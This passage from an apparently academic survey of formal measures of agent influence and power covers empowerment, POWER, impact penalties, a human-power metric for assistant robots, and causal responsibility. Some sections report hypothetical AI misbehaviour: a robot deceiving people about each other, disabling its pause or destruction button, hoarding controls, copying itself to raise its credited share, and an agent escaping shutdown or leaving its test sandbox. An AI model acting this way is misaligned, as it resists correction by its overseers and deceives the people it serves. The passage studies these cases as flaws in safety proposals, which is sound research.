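The first reply is less convincing in reverse, because it implies that the tank system had no influence since its rule left it no alternative. The townspeople would instead compare its rule with a different one. Maximising over a set of alternative policies doesn't fix this alone, because the formula scores each policy separately. If the set contains only "always open" and "always shut", each scores zero and so does the maximum. The valve has 1 bit of empowerment only if the set also contains a policy that chooses between open and shut at random. Potential empowerment therefore depends on treating the agent's choice as a random variable, even if no real agent would choose at random.

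In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) similarly conclude that an agent that deterministically pursues a known goal generates no directed information. If an observer doesn't know which goal the agent has, the goal itself supplies the randomness, and the directed information equals what the course of events reveals about the goal. They call maximising directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising directed information requires random behaviour, which an agent pursuing a goal usually avoids.

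### A policy that maximises plasticity

Many researchers have trained agents to seek empowerment, but none had tried to maximise plasticity in this sense until Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derived a method for Markov decision processes. A Bellman equation breaks a long-term problem into single steps, by setting the value of a situation equal to the best immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Theirs is

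V(s, a) = max over π of E[ log₂( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V(s′, a′) ].

The agent takes action a in state s, reaches state s′, and then takes action a′. The discount factor γ is below 1. The denominator q is the probability an observer would assign to a′ before learning s′. The logarithm is therefore large when a′ is much more probable once s′ is known, and its average is the mutual information between the new state and the next action.

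To show that the equation has exactly one solution, Lucas and Precup start from two different guesses for V and apply the right-hand side to both. The logarithms cancel when the results are compared, so each round shrinks the largest gap between the guesses by at least the factor γ. The computation is still awkward because q depends on what the agent would do in every possible next state, so one can't choose the best action for each state separately. They prove that deterministic policies are enough, which leaves a finite but rapidly growing number of combinations, and discard the poor ones with a method from the knapsack problem (how to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit).

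In a test world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero bits of empowerment, as one would expect of a deterministic policy. In a larger test world, the agent chose a room where every move sent it to a random square over a room where its moves worked reliably.

This result probably reflects the objective more than the algorithm. An agent that maximises plasticity seeks out anything unpredictable that it can respond to, even if there is nothing to learn from it. Lucas and Precup also note that their equation doesn't quite match the definition by Abel and colleagues, because it conditions only on the previous state and action instead of the whole history. Early in the computation, policies with equal value also differed in their total plasticity.

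### Whether people look for empowerment

A curious learning agent can waste time on random noise, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Empowerment avoids this problem because television static doesn't respond to anything the agent does. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes empowerment a good guide for learning causes. On a common philosophical account, a cause is something one could change to change something else. Someone who looks for actions with varied and predictable results will therefore tend to find causes.

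In a test of the idea, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines, each with three slots, turn one star into another. One machine always produced the same size of star, whichever slot received the original. Another produced a large, medium or small star depending on the slot. The third produced the three sizes at random. If each slot is used equally often, the mutual information between the slot and the star's size is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the second machine and zero for the other two.

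The experimenters then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. The correct choice was the new slot on the matching machine, which 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults picked. Both groups also applied the pattern to new objects, using the same machine to make hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

Asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 per cent of children chose the matching machine, 31 per cent the constant one and 20 per cent the random one. Among adults the shares were 75, 18 and 7 per cent. (The paper prints 66.7 per cent for the last figure, but its test statistics imply 6.7.) Asked which machine they would keep to play with, 59 per cent of adults still chose the matching machine, while the children were almost evenly divided.

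A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. The slot determined the star's size on one machine and its brightness on the other, while another feature varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46 per cent of children and 63 per cent of adults picked the one correct slot out of eight.

These results show that even young children can tell a controllable feature from a random one. They are weaker evidence that people seek empowerment for its own sake, because most of the tasks required a particular object, and anyone who wants a small hat has a reason to choose the machine that makes small hats on demand. Empowerment also doesn't explain why participants preferred the constant machine to the random one for work, since neither machine provides any. The question about play comes closer to testing preference without a goal, and the children showed no clear favourite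 when asked it.

### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents that act by writing text. It measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's action and a randomly chosen later state, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. Because this measure uses the agent's own policy instead of the best possible one, it measures actual influence in the terms used here.

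Counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. So the researchers used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They then trained neural networks to match later observations to earlier ones, with and without the action as an input. The empowerment estimate is how much including the action improves the matching on average.

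They checked the method on a small grid game with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. In both games they could also calculate the right answer, and the rank correlation between estimate and answer across states was between 0.80 and 0.94. Without instructions to reason step by step before acting, the agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and their rewards fell too.

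The next test used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and four models that newer ones have since overtaken (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B). In three of the four areas, effective empowerment correlated strongly with the rewards the agents earned (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). It didn't on the shopping site, perhaps because the agents' difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than finding the pages. Pooling all the WebArena results gave a correlation of only 0.39.

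In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. The average score for typing valid login details was 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The true quantity can't be negative, so the minus sign is an approximation error. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such a score to detect when an agent gains access to something, without a list of dangerous actions made in advance.

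A fixed deterministic policy also scores zero on this measure, so some of the variation in the agents' behaviour must come from elsewhere. It comes partly from the random sampling of text and partly from the prompts, which gave the agents many different goals. In two runs that pass through the same state with different goals, an agent will take different actions and, if it is competent, end up in different places. This probably explains much of the measure's link with performance. It also means that a monitor watching an agent with a single goal and a consistent policy might record very little, even as the agent takes control of a server.

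### Effects outside the sensors, and outcomes that don't matter

An agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can observe the result. A factory that poisons a river has no empowerment over the fish if it doesn't monitor the water, and the owners of a factory that does monitor it could lower the factory's score by removing the sensors. This is reasonable in a measure designed to guide a robot, which can use only the differences it can detect, but it is a serious defect in a measure of what an AI system could do to other people.

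To fix this, both Song and colleagues and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace the agent's observations with the state of the world, but then every difference in the state counts. If the state includes a record of the exact start, the chaotic effects in DISTURBANCE count again, just as they do when one compares the world with and without the agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead uses a "sensor" that selects which components of the future state count. The sensor could include the river and leave out the air currents, but the formula does not specify how to choose it.

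A related objection is that empowerment counts how many outcomes an agent can produce and ignores how much they matter. A dial with a million distinguishable brightness levels gives about 20 bits, whereas the breaker that supplies a hospital gives 1 bit. Some of the language-model agents unintentionally raised their scores this way. In tasks on a simulated copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5 left the test site for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a retail customer-service test, where every model almost always failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

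Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a robot is supposed to assist a person. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. The robot can set up the world in one of two ways. In the first, the person can reach any of the goals but can affect nothing else. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible courses of events and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. In the second, the goals are out of reach, but the person has a board of seven switches that do nothing useful and can flip one or none of them at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block all four goals and provide the switches.

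Adding more switches or steps would make the gap arbitrarily large. A sensor that ignored the switches would reverse the ranking, but its designer would have to know that the person doesn't care about the switches.

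## Power to reach many different goals

Empowerment scored a board of useless switches higher than the ability to reach four things that a person might want. To avoid this, a measure needs some information about the value of outcomes, which can come from goals. Since an agent's actual goal may be unknown or may change, several researchers average over a wide range of possible goals. Each outcome is then weighted by its value under those goals, and differences that are irrelevant to all of them don't affect the measure.

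Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call the resulting quantity POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with most things they might want, and a person who is tied up has very little power.

### The POWER formula

The world is a Markov decision process, and a goal is a reward function R, which gives a number to each state. Let V*(s) be the most reward that the agent could collect from state s onward if it followed the best policy for R, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. Then

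POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where E is the average over a distribution D of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so if every state had a reward of 0.3, POWER would be 0.3.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. From one state, the agent can move to any of three others and stay there forever. For a patient agent (γ close to 1), only the final state matters, so for each reward function it picks the best of the three. The largest of three uniform numbers is below x with probability x³, so its mean is 3/4. A state that leads to only one lasting outcome scores 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward that outcome has. In general, a state with k lasting outcomes scores k/(k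 + 1).

An option can also add less POWER than a second lasting outcome would. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move back and forth between that state and a neighbouring one, but can't stay in the neighbouring one, its POWER is 7/12, which is between the values for one and two lasting outcomes.

An agent with no influence therefore scores 1/2 here, not 0, so only the excess over 1/2 measures what an agent can do. This excess grows very slowly with the number of outcomes. Going from three outcomes to a thousand raises POWER from 0.75 to 0.999, but raises empowerment from 1.6 to 10 bits.

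Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.01. So a patient agent's POWER changes very little after anything the agent can quickly undo. This seems right for a measure of long-run options, but it makes POWER a poor guide to brief interventions, such as a ten-minute blackout.

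### How the choice of goals changes the ranking

Independent uniform rewards are one possible choice of D. Suppose the reward for the lone outcome in the example is instead drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1, while the other three outcomes keep their old range. The state that leads to the lone outcome now scores 0.8, which is higher than the other state's 3/4. In the extreme case, where every goal rewards only the lone outcome, the state that leads to it scores 1 and the other scores 0. With a suitable D, even the shutdown state can have the highest POWER of any state.

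Turner and colleagues reply that the original ranking holds for most distributions, where "most" is counted over the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards under any given D. In the example, any of the four outcomes could have the favourable range from 0.6 to 1. If the lone outcome has it, that outcome's state ranks higher. In the other three arrangements, the state with three outcomes ranks higher, with a value above 0.8 compared with 0.5.

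The general theorem applies when the options at state A include a copy of the options at state B, up to a relabelling of states. For every D that ranks B above A, swapping the original outcomes with their copies gives a D that ranks A above B. So at least as many arrangements of D rank A higher as rank B higher.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that more options usually mean more power, but it has limits. It counts every arrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are likelier than others because designers try to specify good rewards. The theorem compares two states at a time, and the arrangements that support one comparison may not support the next. Many situations also don't contain copies of one another's options. A seat in parliament and a large bank balance open up different options, so which gives more POWER depends on D.

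POWER depends heavily on D. If every brightness level has its own independent reward, a brightness dial with a million levels scores almost 1 and the hospital's breaker scores 2/3. If rewards depend only on whether the hospital has electricity, the dial scores 1/2, which means no influence, and the breaker still scores 2/3. POWER can therefore ignore trivial differences only if someone has already decided which differences are trivial.

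Averaging also requires a common scale. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and one state satisfies only the first while another satisfies only the second. If satisfying either goal is worth 1, both states score 1/2. Multiplying the first goal's rewards by 1,000 would not change how an agent pursues that goal, but it would raise the first state's score to 500.

### Options that the agent cannot find

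V* is the value of the best policy, whether or not the agent could discover that policy. For example, a prisoner may be held behind a door with a combination lock and not know the combination. For every goal that requires being outside, the best policy is to enter the right combination on the first attempt, so the prisoner's POWER is almost as high as if the door were unlocked.

Turner and colleagues present optimal policies as an idealisation. They acknowledge that most real tasks involve hidden information and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to still hold because training pushes policies towards optimality. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. This is a good reply when the question is how trained agents tend to behave, but measuring the prisoner's power requires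 a model of what the prisoner knows.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the impact of an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The designer supplies reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ in addition to the main one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could collect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

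penalty(s, a) = ∑ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent receives its main reward minus λ times the penalty, after dividing the penalty by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner changes them to 7 and 6.5. The penalty is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and with λ = 0.67 the push reduces the reward by 0.67 × 3.5/16, or about 0.15.

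Gains count as well as losses because an agent that is off can't attain anything. If only losses counted, escaping shutdown would be free.

Comparing values only one step ahead can still underestimate this effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent has two chances to disable its off switch. Disabling it at the first chance has a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. If the comparison is instead with an agent that is actually shut down, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the values after several idle steps, as with the falling vase.

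They tested the method in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full version of the method avoided all three and passed two tests for perverse incentives. Five random goals were enough for good behaviour, which they take as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. This result is probably easier to show in a gridworld, where a random reward function covers every state, than in a town, where a handful of goals would leave most things out.

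The agent receives no penalty for influence that leaves its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals unchanged. If none of those goals concerns fish, it can poison the river without penalty. If they concern only the water supply, it can also demolish a pump and build an equally good one elsewhere. The penalty also depends only on the agent's own abilities, so a robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key receives little penalty, because it can still do nearly everything it could before. Heitzig and Potham criticize both attainable utility preservation and the earlier penalty for lost reachability for leaving out other people's abilities.

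The penalty can therefore be zero even when removing the agent would change something. This is partly an advantage for a safety penalty. In DISTURBANCE, a blind shift doesn't affect the agent's prospects, so it adds no penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* names three other weaknesses. Someone has to compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to set λ, and the method gives no guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur. The proposed extension allows other scores in place of the values Qᵢ and adjusts λ while the system runs, which limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

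### The power of people with limited rationality

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system, which they call the robot, should increase the power of the people around it without trying to learn what those people want. They want a measure of power that can be computed step by step and compared between people, favours reliable outcomes, and gives the robot reasons to keep commitments and share information.

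A goal here is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as being in a certain place. Its value is the probability that it happens (discounted if it takes time), so achieving one goal can't be worth 1,000 times as much as achieving another. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each possible goal, the robot estimates how promising each action looks to the person. It assumes that the person expects other people to follow social norms, and expects the robot to do the worst thing that it hasn't committed itself not to do.
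2. The robot predicts what the person will do. With some probability the person acts out of habit, which also reflects norms. Otherwise the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the estimated chance of success. With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person more reliably picks the best action.
3. It calculates the probability V(g) that the person would really reach goal g, given this behaviour, the robot's actual policy and its best estimate of what others will do.
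4. It combines the goals into W = log₂ ∑ V(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

The first step is pessimistic in order to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not to be realistic. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and there are two unlabelled buttons. The person can only guess which to press, so each goal has a 1/2 probability of being achieved, and with ζ = 2 the person's power is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. If the robot simply does A, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a sufficiently rational person has almost 1 bit.

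With ζ = 2, a person who can choose among k certain outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance instead picks among k equally likely outcomes, the person has −log₂ k bits. The table gives this metric and POWER for the test worlds, assuming a fully rational agent whose possible goals concern only the outcome.

| World | POWER | Human-power metric |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| MASKED, agent can't see the coin | 1/2 | −1 bit |
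| MASKED, agent sees the coin before acting | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| THERMOSTAT, agent sees the disturbance | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| BACKUP, A alone while B stays at 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| BACKUP, A and B together | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| DISTURBANCE, agent can't see the start | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| PREDICTOR, after the rival has set Y | 1/2 | 0 |

Both measures separate control from disturbance. They also do better than empowerment in MASKED when the agent learns the coin only after acting. Empowerment was 1 bit in that case, but the two measures stay at 1/2 and −1 bit if the goals concern only the light. The human-power metric also distinguishes a fixed outcome from one left to chance, while POWER treats them alike.

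Limited rationality makes long menus less valuable. Suppose each of k actions achieves a different goal, and β = 2. With six actions, the person picks the right one about 60 per cent of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With 100 actions, the person picks the right one only 7 per cent of the time, and power falls to about −1 bit. Power is highest with roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) actions, or six in this case. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the model assumes the menu is unsorted, whereas people can find a name among thousands in an alphabetical list.

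### From one person to a population

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham published a follow-up that takes the model of human behaviour as given and derives most of the formulas from axioms. For an individual, they require that goals contribute independently, which makes power a function of a sum over goals. Transferring capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so each term in the sum must be convex. Delaying everything equally must not change any ranking, so each term must have the form V^ζ. The power in two unrelated situations must add up, so the function applied to the sum must be a logarithm.

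The individual values I then go into an aggregate for everyone:

P = −log₂ ∑ 2^(−ξI).

The sum runs over people, and the parameter ξ controls aversion to inequality. An extremely powerful person contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the result depends mostly on those with little power. A further formula combines the values of P over time:

L = −log₂ E[ (∑ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ ].

Here η sets the aversion to periods of low power, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. The axioms also permit formulas with the opposite attitudes, so Heitzig and Potham choose the signs they want. They also choose the simplest formula for goal attainment, for pragmatic reasons.

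They select ξ partly to protect a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, no gain in power for one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0. This protection weakens quickly as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If one drops to 0 and the others rise to 10 bits, P increases to about −0.003, so the robot would favor the change. Their general condition is that k beneficiaries can't outweigh the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the gains of eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and the metric would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

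The robot is more likely to choose actions with a higher L, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham expect the metric to miss some aspects of power, and think that fully maximising it might push those aspects to bad extremes.

### The gridworld experiment

The 2025 paper tests the idea in a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated person. The person wants to reach a particular square but is behind a locked door that only the robot can open. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, and treats every open square as a possible goal. It first learns how the person would behave for each goal, then learns its own policy for increasing the person's power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and discount factors of 0.99.

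In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. No reward was defined in terms of keys or doors. The robot took these steps because they gave the person access to more squares.

This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour without knowledge of the person's goal. But it doesn't test the features that set the metric apart. There was only one person, so power couldn't be distributed between people. An agent that maximised the person's empowerment would also have a reason to open the door, because opening it increases the number of squares the person can reach. The 2026 paper adds theory and worked examples but no new experiment.

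### Unwanted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham list several ways in which a robot that follows their objective might act against people's wishes.

A robot may gain more power than the people it helps. In one example, the robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some feature of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the ones they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody else can use would delay opening the next box.

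The robot may also deceive people about each other. Suppose two people each have one goal. Each succeeds with probability 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/6 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other succeeds for certain. If both have correct beliefs, only one will cooperate. But if the robot persuades each that the other won't cooperate, both will. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this deception raises P from −3.3 bits to −1.8 bits.

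The robot may resist being turned off. It usually keeps a pause button working, but it disables a button that would destroy it unless people are very unlikely to press that button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if it thinks people depend heavily on the robot. In a numerical example from 2026, the robot's help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100, and the pause button stays enabled only if the person presses it less than about one time in eleven. A person who often wants to pause the robot would lose the ability to do so, which is a serious flaw in a safety proposal.

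Small modelling choices also affect how the robot responds to commands. If a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version. This is because only the 2026 formula discounts the time taken by the first round of questions.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether the listed effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That reply holds only if the metric captures what matters about power, and the examples give reason to doubt that it does. Heitzig and Potham also suggest addressing the deception by penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

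### Preserving power instead of increasing it

A more modest use of the metric is as a constraint. The robot pursues some other task, but may take only actions that keep people's power from declining in the long run. For ρ = 1, Heitzig and Potham write the condition for an action in state s as

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s))/(1 − γ),

where s′ is the next state. The right-hand side is the value that 2^(−L) would have if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. This gives a formal meaning to preserving people's agency, in the sense of their ability to pursue goals of their own.

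The baseline is the present level of power, not what would happen without the robot. If a flood is about to ruin the town whatever the robot does, no action satisfies the condition. If people were about to gain a great deal of power, the robot could prevent the gain and still satisfy the condition.

The condition also does not depend on people's actual goals. Suppose Oberman's adviser persuaded everyone in a town to want only what it recommends. A metric that averages over possible goals would show no loss as long as the townspeople could still pursue other goals if they adopted them, but many people would say the town had lost its agency. To detect the change, a measure would have to account for where people's goals come from as well as how well people could achieve them.

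### Who writes the list of goals

The human-power metric depends on its list of possible goals as much as POWER depends on D. In the earlier example with the useless switches, a list of the four real goals gives the person log₂ 4 = 2 bits when all four are attainable, and the switches add nothing. But if the list includes every pattern of switches, the switches can again count for more than the real goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a list leaves the metric open to distortion and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others.

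In 2026 they suggest that every state of the world model could count as a possible goal, which avoids having to choose a list. The measured power then depends on how much detail the model includes. A person choosing between two trains has 1 bit of power under the 2025 formula with ζ = 2. If the model also records a coin toss that nobody can influence, there are four outcomes, and the person can reach any particular one with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the person's power drops to 0 bits. Each further coin in the model subtracts another bit, even though the person still has the same choice of trains.

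In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single final states as goals partly because such goals would work poorly when someone refines the model. Broader goals, such as catching the first train however the coins land, avoid this problem, but someone has to decide which outcomes to group into one goal.

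## Dividing influence among several agents

In BACKUP, where either agent's action alone would have made Y equal to 1, removal gives the pair an influence of 1 and each member an influence of 0. These values don't help someone who has to pay, blame or regulate the two agents separately. One response is to ask whose actions caused the outcome in this particular case, and another is to treat the outcome as a joint product and divide it into shares.

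### Which actions caused the outcome

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test applies removal to a single case, so it fails in BACKUP. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises a definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced in 2001. Given a structural causal model and the actual values of its noise terms, the revised definition counts the setting X = x of one or more variables as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

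1. X was in fact x, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is another setting x′ of X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In BACKUP, A = 1 fails the second condition because Y would still have been 1 if A had been 0, whether or not B is held at its actual value of 1. The pair of actions meets the second condition, because Y would have been 0 if both had been 0. It also meets the third, since neither action meets the second condition alone. So the pair is a cause of Y = 1, and each action is what Halpern calls part of a cause. If Y had required both agents, changing either action would have changed the outcome, so each would have been a cause by itself.

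The 2001 version allowed W to take values that it didn't actually have. With B set to 0, Y would have depended on A, so A = 1 was a cause. This is closer to ordinary speech, but it gives the same answer whether the two agents back each other up or depend on each other.

Halpern's restriction to actual values is useful when one agent brings about the outcome before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A model that records only who threw is the same as BACKUP. If we add a variable for whether each rock hit the bottle, the model also records that Billy's rock didn't. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so his throw isn't even part of a cause.

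### Degrees of responsibility

These verdicts are all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the 2001 definition to derive a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's action. An action that isn't a cause scores 0. In BACKUP, B has to change before A matters, so k = 1 and each agent scores 1/2.

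Suppose eleven people choose between two candidates. If the result is 6 to 5, any one of the winner's six voters could have reversed it by switching, so k = 0 and each of them has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before a given voter's switch can change the winner, so k = 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

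Responsibility measures how close each agent was to being decisive, so the values don't have to add up to 1 as shares would. The six winning voters in the close election have a total responsibility of 6, and the eleven in the unanimous one have a total of 11/6. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to check a system's fault tolerance, since a component with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure. An operator with two AI systems in a power station would want both to have low responsibility.

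The definition of responsibility assumes the facts are known. For cases where the agent was uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the agent's beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what an agent should have believed, as a court might for a doctor who failed to check a patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intention out of both measures.

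Even deciding whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete under Halpern's definition, so no known method is fast for every large model. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply this definition, together with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame, to plans that a team fails to complete. They prove that for many such plans, causes, responsibility and blame can be computed in polynomial time.

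### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce shares. It needs a number v(S) for every group S of agents, which here is the outcome if only the agents in S act. Imagine the agents joining one at a time in a random order. An agent's share is the average amount by which the outcome changes when it joins:

φⱼ = ∑ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

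where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain agent j.

In BACKUP, v is 0 for the empty group and 1 for A alone, for B alone and for both. A raises the outcome from 0 to 1 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, so its share is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. B's share is the same. The table compares the three methods. In the voting examples, an agent that leaves a group votes for the other candidate.

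| Case | Halpern's 2015 definition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP, each agent | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outcome needs both agents, each agent | Cause | 1 | 1/2 |
| Vote of 6 to 5, each winning voter | Cause | 1 | 1/6 |
| Vote of 11 to 0, each voter | Part of a cause | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The shares always add up to the total change, but they are the same whether the agents are substitutes or partners. You therefore can't tell from a share of 1/2 whether the station could do without one of its AI systems.

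The shares also depend on the values of groups that never formed. In BACKUP nobody has ever seen A act without B, so v for A alone must come from the model. The modeller must assume that A would behave the same way if B were absent, although an operator with no backup might run the system more cautiously. The modeller must also decide what happens when no agent acts. If the engineers would take over, the outcome is 1 for every group, including the empty one, and both shares fall to 0. The formula also gives every order of joining equal weight. If the station would only have bought B as a spare for A, one could argue that A deserves the whole share.

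Copying raises another difficulty. If B's owner replaces it with two copies, either of which could run the station, there are three agents, each with a share of 1/3. The owner's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though the electricity supply has not changed. An AI system that can copy itself could increase its share in the same way, unless the modeller counts all the copies as one agent.

### Effects that pass through other agents

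So far we have treated the agents' actions as independent. In most organisations, an agent's action also changes what the others do next. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for influencing other agents' actions. This reward depends only on how one action affects another, not on whether the changed action affects the outcome.

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) measure how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through the responses of chosen agents. In their main example, an AI system and a clinician treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends a treatment at each step, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts, and the patient dies, but a simulation shows that the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended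 E. This could be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have distrusted E and given something else, in which case the AI deserves little credit for the patient's survival in the simulation.

The calculation uses three worlds.

1. The AI recommends E, and we note what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did, and we note what the AI does later.
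3. The AI recommends C and later repeats its actions from the second world, while the clinician takes the actions noted in the first.

The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in the third world minus the chance in the second. If the clinician would have accepted E, then in the third world the clinician accepts C as well. The patient dies, and the effect is 0. If the clinician would have overridden E with a treatment that works, the same treatment saves the patient in the third world, and the effect is 1. For any group N of agents, the general formula is

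ASE(N) = P(Y = y in the third world | τ) − P(Y = y | τ),

where τ is the record of what happened. The last term is 1 or 0, because the record shows the outcome.

An older approach, path-specific effects, compares only two worlds and removes some of the arrows in the causal graph. It gives poor results when agents respond to each other over several steps. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment could then affect when the clinician steps in, by changing the patient's condition. The path-specific effect is still always 0, because the method removes the arrow from the treatment to the patient's condition. If that arrow is kept, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

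### The condition on the noise

The third world combines actions from two different histories. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that in general neither observations nor experiments can determine the effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. They therefore add a condition called noise monotonicity. For each variable, somebody has to put its possible values in an order such that

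f(c, u₁) ≤ f(c, u₂) whenever u₁ < u₂,

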